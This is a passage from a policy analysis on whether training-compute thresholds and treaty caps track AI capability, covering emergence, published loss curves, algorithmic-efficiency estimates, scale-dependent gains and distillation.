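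Hooker also argues that today's networks use compute inefficiently. Training minimises the average error, so models learn common patterns early and need far more training or capacity to learn rare ones. Most of the gain from a larger model is in these rare cases. She means this as a criticism of scaling, but it also partly supports using compute as a proxy for risk. Expertise in handling a dangerous pathogen, for example, is presumably rare in the training data, so on her account it is the kind of skill that extra compute would improve most.

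The capability a model gains from a given amount of training compute also depends on the kind of model. Code models typically need less compute, while multilingual models need more for each language they cover. A single compute threshold would therefore capture a modest model that covers many languages before it captured a strong coding model.

Hooker's remaining objections concern which compute to count. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, she would count the compute for all of them, since the model's performance depends on them all. Developers can also average the outputs of several separately trained models, or connect models in a sequence, and get a system that performs better than any one of them. If the law counts each model separately, the whole system could stay under the threshold. Careful drafting could probably fix the first problem,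 but the second is harder because someone can combine the models long after their developers finished training them.

### Sudden abilities, or sudden scores?

A cap on training compute assumes something about what models just below it can do. If abilities appear abruptly, which researchers call emergence, a smooth decline in loss gives little warning of them. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic ability is an example. Hooker argues from the frequency of such irregular results that nobody can predict the skills of larger models well enough to justify a particular threshold.

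Sceptics of emergence think that many of the sudden jumps in test results come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, scores 0.1 per cent. The score rises to 3 per cent when accuracy per token is 70 per cent, to 35 per cent when it is 90 per cent, and to 60 per cent when it is 95 per cent. Steady improvement in accuracy per token can therefore leave the score near zero for a long time before it rises sharply. Multiple-choice results also depend on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong answers on offer, which the average loss does not measure.

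Later work has mostly supported the sceptics about the shape of the curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) fits benchmark results directly to the training budget. It reports that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. It also finds that this direct method extrapolates better than predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss. These results go against Hooker's claim that scaling laws hold only for loss, although a developer trying to get the most from a capped run would not keep the ratio fixed.

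With the S-shaped curve in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, scores can also jump while capability improves steadily. On a benchmark with a steepness, s, of 5, a model whose capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores under 1 per cent, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. At the average rate of improvement with compute across the three Llama families, gaining that unit takes about 380 times as much compute, but someone who tested only a few widely spaced models would see a sudden jump.

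Regulators need to predict the leap, and none of this makes that easy. Placing the curve requires knowing how difficult the benchmark is, and Ho and colleagues concede that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet. Hooker's practical point therefore holds even if she is wrong about the cause. She grants that predictability varies by skill. Code generation has followed a fairly predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been erratic. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

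### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

Laboratories rarely disclose the loss of their models, so until late 2026 outsiders studied the second link mostly with open-weight models. On 22 November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released his company's figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the variety of techniques in modern AI is a little misleading, because most of them harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He wants developers to compare their progress on that process and to base shared safety standards on it.

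Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and scores on its version of the ECI. The figures below are from his article, as cited in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
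| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet they are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index. For comparison, Epoch's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. The scale that Ho and colleagues built a year earlier also puts GPT-4.5 (2.09) below o1 (2.28) and o3 (2.51).

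OpenAI's o1 and o3 differ from GPT-4o mostly in their post-training, which used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length before answering. Some of the difference also comes from the extra compute they use for each answer. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training helps it access that knowledge. Pretraining loss is measured before post-training, so it doesn't reflect any improvement from that stage.

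The three Claude models are perhaps a cleaner case, since they share a name and are more alike. Their scores still spread over ten points at nearly the same loss.

These figures undermine the argument that links compute to ability through loss, but they don't directly show that total training compute fails as a proxy. A legal compute count that covers reinforcement learning would include some of what OpenAI did to produce o3. OpenAI has not said how many FLOP that took, and Raschka notes that its chart plots loss against date and omits training compute. A rough calculation suggests that the count would still miss most of the gain. If reinforcement learning had doubled the total compute behind GPT-4o, the average Llama slope implies an improvement of about 0.12 on Ho and colleagues' scale, whereas the actual difference between GPT-4o and o3 was 0.74.

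Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for the same break in the overall trend by comparing eight possible curves on four measures of ability. On three, the curves that best predicted later results had a separate trend for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and then progress about two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. The three measures that sped up all lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answer. The gap between loss and ability may well be smaller for other skills.

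Loss is still informative. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The pretrained model's loss and the finished model's release date together explained 90 per cent of the variation in ECI scores. But at the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points with each later year of release, about half as fast as the best open-weight models were improving overall. Two models with the same loss, released at opposite ends of the sample period, would be expected to differ by around 10 points.

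#### How far to trust the loss figures

Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Even within one company, the units can change if it replaces its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, with one that makes longer tokens. If the new tokenizer turned the same text into 10 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the text exactly as well as before would show an 11 per cent higher loss per token. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart does not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This could distort the early part of the curve, though it should matter less for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 if they share a tokenizer.

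The shape of the curve is also disputed. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. On the earlier trend, GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o equalled more than a year of progress, but it added less ability than OpenAI got from reinforcement learning.

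The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but accepts that it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. Ivanov, linking to a post by Ord, describes the more specific worry that newer models train on more code, so their loss on a code test would fall faster than their loss on text in general. He measured his open-weight models on web text, on code and on a mixture of other data, and his main result hardly changed. That is some reassurance about testing on code, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI's curve really bends in early 2026, since none of his models came from the closed laboratories.

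Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If the curve is roughly right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, would on this reading have come from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Loss has fallen quickly again since the bend, and at Anthropic at least, loss and ability have lately moved together. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, an unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher ability score than the best Claude on sale.

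### Strong across the whole range, weak near a cap

How well compute predicts ability depends heavily on which models are compared. Suppose ability rises with log compute at the slope of 0.22 that Ho and colleagues found across all models, which is a generous estimate, and that models with equal compute vary in ability with a standard deviation of 0.25. The second figure is invented, but it is only about a third of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The correlation between log compute and ability would then be about 0.95 for models spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. It would be 0.5 for models within a single factor of ten and 0.27 for models within a factor of three.

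The relationship between training compute and capability is the same over wide and narrow ranges of compute, but the importance of other factors differs. Over five orders of magnitude, the differences in compute are large enough to outweigh all other factors. Among models of similar size, data quality, training method and post-training matter more than the remaining differences in compute.

Near the top of the range, a real model trained with less compute can perform as well as one trained with much more. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4 and, according to Ho and colleagues, trained it with around a fifth of the compute. The two performed similarly, with GPT-5 getting a slightly higher ability score. A compute threshold set between them would have caught Grok 4 and missed GPT-5, which would be a mistake if the aim was to catch the more able model.

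At least some models trained with less than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP are more capable than one trained with more. Grok 3 passed the threshold in February 2025. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases far less, 机器之心 reports. They include models that advanced the frontier of capability. This was possible partly because developers had learned to get more from each FLOP since Grok 3.

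A cap would create many more comparisons of this kind, because developers would have a strong reason to train right up to it. Under the same assumptions, and if the scatter follows a bell curve, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable than one trained with 10^22 more than 99 per cent of the time. The MIRI draft forbids training a model with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP but lets inspectors approve one trained with 8 × 10^23. The larger training run would produce the more capable model only about 60 per cent of the time.

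## How fast does the compute needed for a given ability fall?

As methods improve, developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability, so a fixed cap allows increasingly capable models. Published estimates of this decline range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. If an ability now takes 10^26 FLOP to reach, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would block it for about six years at the slowest estimated rate and for little more than one year at the fastest.

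### How long a cap lasts

Researchers call these better methods and data algorithmic progress, or software progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives two examples: OpenAI's first reasoning models, and the field's switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The usual measure is how much training compute the improvement saves at a fixed level of ability. If efficiency grows m-fold a year, an ability that takes C FLOP today will take, after t years,

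C(t) = C / m^t

Setting this equal to a cap, K, and solving for t gives the time until the ability fits under the cap:

t = ln(C / K) / ln(m)

If training a model with a given ability takes 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^24, the compute needed has to fall a hundredfold before a model under the cap can have that ability. This takes about 2.6 years if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, and about 4.2 years if it falls threefold.

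The same progress raises a developer's effective compute, which is the FLOP in a training run multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date, or F × m^t. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer who trains at the 10^24 FLOP cap three years from now would get as much out of the run as from 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. At threefold a year, the equivalent would be 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. In both cases an inspector would count 10^24 FLOP and find the run lawful.

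The formula assumes that m is the same for every year, ability and size of training run. None of these assumptions is reliable, and the last is probably the least accurate.

### From twofold to sixtyfold a year

Anson Ho and several co-authors produced the standard early estimate in 2024, using language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given pretraining result halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time was five to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly drop of between about 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Their data end before the first reasoning models and largely exclude post-training.

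In December 2025, Ho and colleagues used their common scale of ability to arrive at a higher figure, about sixfold a year. On that scale, ability = k × ln(F) + b, and better methods raise b. If b rises by d each year, a developer can keep ability constant while reducing ln(F) by d/k, so

m = e^(d/k)

Because k is in the exponent, a small error in k makes a large difference to m. Suppose d is 0.3, a figure invented for illustration. Efficiency then grows 4.5-fold a year with Llama 2's slope of 0.20, but 12-fold a year with Llama 3.1's flatter slope of 0.12.

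MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a much faster rate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently. "Catch-up" progress is how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for an ability that somebody has already reached. This is the right quantity for a cap, which is supposed to keep known abilities out of reach.

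The sixtyfold figure is probably too high. Newer models may have seen benchmark questions during training, or their developers may have tuned them to do well on popular tests. Fitting a line to record-holders also tends to select models whose compute outsiders have underestimated. Reasoning models, meanwhile, need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. That is a fair objection to the figure as a measure of overall efficiency, but a weak one when debating training caps, which don't count the compute used for answers.

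At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated the gains from individual innovations and combined them into a total of about 2.1-fold a year, over roughly the same period as the 2024 study.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Years for 10^26 to fall to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 6.2 |
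| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark ability | about 6-fold | 2.6 |
| MIRI | Benchmark ability, 2023–2025, with post-training | 16-fold to 60-fold | 1.7 to 1.1 |

The estimates differ largely because the studies measured different things. The two lower estimates cover pretraining in the years before developers made large gains from reinforcement learning. For a treaty concerned with what finished models can do, the rate should include those gains, so sixfold seems a better working figure than threefold. Barnett's argument about restraint depends on a rate, but he cites the range from 3 to 60 without choosing a figure.

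### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues also found that many innovations help large training runs a great deal but do little for small ones. This may matter more for a cap than their headline rate. For developers whose budgets grew with those of notable models, about fourfold a year, efficiency rose around 3,360-fold over some eleven years. Innovations that depend on scale contributed a factor of 1,309, or 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Improvements that help runs of every size equally contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

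Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress. If they are right, a cap on training compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because developers could no longer move up to the scales where a new method helps most.

In an example with made-up numbers, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, supposes that a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If that factor grew by the same ratio with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be about 1.8 at 10^22 FLOP and 3.1 at 10^24. A developer at the MIRI draft's cap would keep most of the benefit of a method that already works at large scale, but would lose the further gains from scaling up.

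Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how much of the measured progress would remain if training compute stayed constant. He is interested in whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI software on a fixed stock of chips, but the question also applies to a cap, which holds training compute constant too. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model. The company would record an efficiency gain of about 3.3. To measure the gain at constant compute, it should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain is 2.5.

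These numbers are also invented, but they show how large the correction might be. If the compute needed falls 3.3-fold a year, a hundredfold fall takes about 3.8 years. At 2.5-fold a year, it takes five. Davidson thinks the correction is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. By contrast, compute grew more than a millionfold over the eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues cover. Davidson's conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

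### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which shows how far efficiency has already improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credits algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do. He also said that outsiders had usually overestimated Anthropic's compute. The total includes reinforcement learning, so leaving out everything but pretraining doesn't explain why it is low. On these figures, most of the 2026 Claude models used too little compute to meet California's definition of a frontier model.

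The next day backslashN (2026), writing on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. *backslashN's Shortform* focuses mainly on Plan A, which would have companies publish their new algorithms. Publication is safe only if every cluster large enough to use the algorithms dangerously is observed. If a frontier model takes less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters must be observed too. Another user concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that the pause could not last as long.

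Vladimir Nesov, who often posts estimates of frontier models' size on the forum, replied that the disclosure covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. The strongest, which Anthropic sells as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods have since cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. If so, matching it today would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. He thinks whether the disclosure undermines a treaty depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

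Nesov's logic is sound, but his numbers are weak evidence. He had guessed that Anthropic's mid-sized Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and backslashN's post prompted him to halve his estimate of the chips involved. His estimate for Fable comes from the same sort of inference. He also suspects that one Opus model learned partly from a larger one, in which case its FLOP count understates the compute Anthropic used to produce it.

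The disclosure shortens the time that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep a frontier model's abilities out of reach. With sixfold yearly progress, that time is 2.6 years if the model needs 10^26 FLOP and 1.9 years if it needs only 3 × 10^25.

The same arithmetic applies to covert projects, which have less compute. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities, could perform around 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would come within reach of that cluster in about three years if the compute needed fell sixfold a year, or 4.8 years if it fell threefold. For a single H100 running for a year, the figures are about 4.5 and 7.3 years. Barnett's worst case, a dangerous model trained on one consumer chip, would presumably come somewhat later. These estimates assume that the gains carry over to small runs, which the work on scale dependence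 gives reason to doubt.

### Did progress speed up in 2026?

An estimate based on data up to 2025 may already be out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimate from a fitted trend that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before. The acceleration could be anywhere from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

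This doesn't mean that m rose sevenfold. Without figures for training compute, outsiders can't tell whether the fall comes from better methods, larger training runs or both. A cap would prevent the larger runs but not the better methods.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, attributes much of the fall to a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model codenamed Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used chips it had not been able to exploit before. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, long enough for another large training run. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened but thinks METR should have included it as the explanation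 to beat.

If gw is right, the sevenfold figure compares an unusually slow period with an unusually fast one. By METR's fitted slopes, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average from February 2024 to November 2026, less than three times the earlier rate. Anthropic's loss curve also fits this account fairly well. METR finds a less distinct acceleration there, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The comparison is loose because the two companies used different test data.

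If Toby Ord is right to suspect that the bend is an artefact of measurement, most of the puzzle disappears. METR has since proposed another explanation for part of it, which is that neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's own shows a break to match the one in loss. In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment and two colleagues suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. OpenAI could have raised benchmark scores by improving this skill in the years when loss hardly moved, then relied more on pretraining. Both indices let models write at length, so they would reflect either kind of progress. Techkoll notes that METR presents this as a hypothesis and says its notes get less review than its reports.

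AI companies hold the best evidence about the current rate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That precaution is reasonable, but officials revising a compute cap would need this information. Even with it, they might disagree, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

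### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that more people can reach an ability that used to require a large budget. The performance effect is that every developer can do more with its budget, so the largest spenders usually discover new abilities first.

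The access effect includes cheaper chips as well as better methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which draws on Pilz and his co-authors, treats FLOP per dollar and performance per FLOP as separate trends that both reduce the hardware needed for a given ability. Given Heim and Koessler's figures for chip prices, an ability that took $70 million of chips in 2024 would cost about $1 million three years later if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold each year, or about $120,000 if it improved sixfold each year.

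The performance effect gives governments some warning. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a company that uses a hundred times as much compute as a smaller rival will be about 2.6 years ahead of it. If a dangerous ability appears first in the larger company's model, governments have roughly that long to prepare before the smaller company can reproduce it. This is a good argument for focusing scrutiny on the largest training runs, as the reporting triggers do.

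A worldwide cap would remove most of that warning. The MIRI draft's cap is low enough that many startups could afford a training run at the cap. Many developers could therefore be working at that size when methods became good enough to produce a dangerous ability, and several might reach that ability within months of each other. The draft's inspectors would be watching, but they would have no larger model in which to see the ability first.

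### Lowering the cap, or starting low

Regulators can respond to algorithmic progress by revising the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend this for reporting triggers, along with other measures, and the MIRI draft and Al Ramiah and colleagues both provide for it. In current law, though, much of the pressure is to raise the number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's trigger from 10^25 to 10^26, and notes that the AI Act allows revisions but sets no automatic formula for them. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers, and put the leading models at around 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

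Raising a reporting trigger makes sense if the aim is to single out the few largest developers, whose runs keep growing. A cap that is meant to keep a fixed set of abilities out of reach has to go down instead. If it falls n-fold a year while efficiency grows m-fold, the effective compute available at the cap after t years is

K × (m / n)^t

Effective compute at the cap stays constant only if the treaty lowers the cap as fast as the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose the treaty lowers the cap threefold a year but the compute needed falls sixfold. Effective compute at the cap then doubles every year, and after five years it is 32 times what the negotiators intended. An expert panel could correct the rate as evidence came in, but the panel Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would lower the threshold after a model had reached some ability with less compute than before, which would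 be too late if that ability were catastrophic.

Even if a cap falls at exactly the right rate, it soon reaches training runs too small for inspectors to police easily. A cap that starts at 10^24 would reach 10^22, the size below which the MIRI draft leaves training runs unmonitored, in 2.6 years if it fell sixfold a year and in 4.2 years if it fell threefold. To lower the cap further, governments would have to monitor much smaller clusters, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a great deal of compute from the start.

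Alternatively, negotiators could leave a margin at the outset. Suppose a dangerous ability would take D FLOP with today's methods, and the compute needed falls by a factor of m each year. A cap that has to hold for T years without revision can then be no higher than D / m^T. Nobody knows D, but if it were 10^27, a ten-year cap could be no higher than 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP for m = 3, or 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP for m = 6. The second figure is less than the 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP that "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, reported for training its larger model.

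A margin can therefore keep a cap effective for a few years, but not for the decades that Scher and colleagues think might be necessary. With the same assumed D, their cap of 10^24 would last 3.9 years if m is sixfold a year, or 6.3 years if it is threefold. They therefore need their draft's restrictions on research into training methods, which are its only measure that acts directly on m.

### How much compute does research on methods need?

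Governments could enforce those restrictions more easily if research on training methods needed large clusters, because inspectors could then find that research the same way they find large training runs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the total FLOP used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware, then asked which innovations would have been possible under various compute limits.

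Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He tested two strict caps separately. One limited the total operations for each innovation to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The other limited the hardware to the capacity of eight H100s, half of what the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under each cap.

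The result counts innovations without weighting them by how much they improved efficiency. If a few innovations produce most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests, it matters a great deal which half survives. Researchers can use little compute to discover a method that improves efficiency only in large runs, which is discouraging for supporters of a cap. The Transformer, for example, accounts for much of the scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, yet its inventors used very little compute by current standards.

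Some of Barnett's data are more favorable to a cap. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required has doubled each year. Researchers may also need large experiments to tell which promising small-scale ideas still work at the frontier, and a cap would prevent those experiments.

But AI could make the compute needed for a given ability fall faster than the rate measured while humans did most of the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that algorithmic progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. Developers can also use an improved training method in their very next run, without waiting for new chips. If a treaty capped training but let people run existing models freely, they could still use those models to look for better methods.

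## How do small and distilled models come to match large ones?

Some of the small models in Hooker's examples are weak evidence against the proxy, because their developers used a lot of compute on them. Distillation is a harder problem for the proxy, because a student model can gain much of a stronger model's ability from a training run that takes very little compute.

### Small in size, large in compute

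Llama 3 8B took about a fifth more compute to train than Chinchilla, which had almost nine times as many parameters. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models were trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as Chinchilla.

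Developers train small models on extra text because small models are cheaper to run, but matching a larger model's loss this way takes more training compute. If both exponents in the scaling law for loss are 0.3, the size term and the data term are equal at the optimal model size. Cutting the model to a third of that size multiplies the size term by 3^0.3, or 1.39. To keep the loss unchanged, the data term has to fall to 0.61 times its original value, which takes 5.2 times as much text. Training then needs 5.2 / 3, or about 1.7 times, the original compute. At a fifth of the optimal size, it needs about five times the original compute. At a tenth, the size term alone nearly equals the original model's whole reducible loss, so no realistic amount of text can keep the loss unchanged.

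A small model that catches up in this way has therefore used more FLOP than the large one, which makes it more likely to cross a compute threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based on Hooker's work, cites Google's Gemma 27B as one of the small models that outperform Falcon 180B. Google reported training that Gemma model on 13 trillion tokens, which takes 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon is nearly seven times as large as Gemma but used less than twice as much compute.

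Some newer models match larger ones even when size is measured in training FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 took between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took the most and scores 148 on the ECI. Grok 4 scores 147, and Epoch's speculative estimate of its training compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the gap would be more than eightfold. Kimi K2.5 came out six months later, but at sixfold yearly progress in training efficiency, that explains a factor of only about 2.7. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and Moonshot may have used other companies' models to help train its own.

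All eight models are below the EU's reporting trigger, and all are at least four times over the cap in the MIRI draft.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the technique in 2015. In their version, the student learns to copy the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible output. For a language model, it minimises

−Σ p_T(x) × log p_S(x)

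where p_T(x) and p_S(x) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token x, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" 70 per cent, "dog" 25 and "car" 5. Ordinary training text shows the student only which word came next. The teacher's probabilities also show it that "dog" would have been a reasonable choice and "car" a poor one.

Companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't reveal enough for this. Most distillation today therefore means training on text that the teacher wrote, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

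The developer first collects questions, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, including the teacher's reasoning if it is visible. The developer then throws out answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly written. Software can do much of this checking in mathematics and programming. The student then trains on the remaining examples by predicting each next token, as in pretraining. Finally, the developer tests the student on new questions, preferably including some from subjects the examples didn't cover.

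The Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a typical case. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 9 × 10^18 FLOP. Alibaba reported pretraining its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, which takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model this size, so the extra training added about a millionth to the compute already used.

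Distillation takes so little compute because the student model already has most of the knowledge it needs from pretraining, and it trains on complete solutions generated by the teacher. With reinforcement learning, the student would have to find those solutions itself, and might fail many times for each success.

### From copied style to copied skill

Early attempts at distillation were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of skills that the examples hardly covered, the training did little to bring the models' performance closer to ChatGPT's. The models had learned its confident, well-organised style but not much of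 its accuracy. Starting from a stronger base model helped far more than adding examples.

By early 2025, developers had stronger base models and teacher models that wrote out long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained several smaller student models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports the scores below and estimates that the data needed was around 4 billion tokens. AIME is an American mathematics contest for school pupils, MATH consists of competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The FLOP columns for the students use the formula 6 × N × D, with 18 trillion tokens for pretraining and 4 billion for distillation.

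| Model | Earlier training, FLOP | Distillation, FLOP | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 4.0 × 10^24 | none | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 3.5 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^20 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 8 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^19 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

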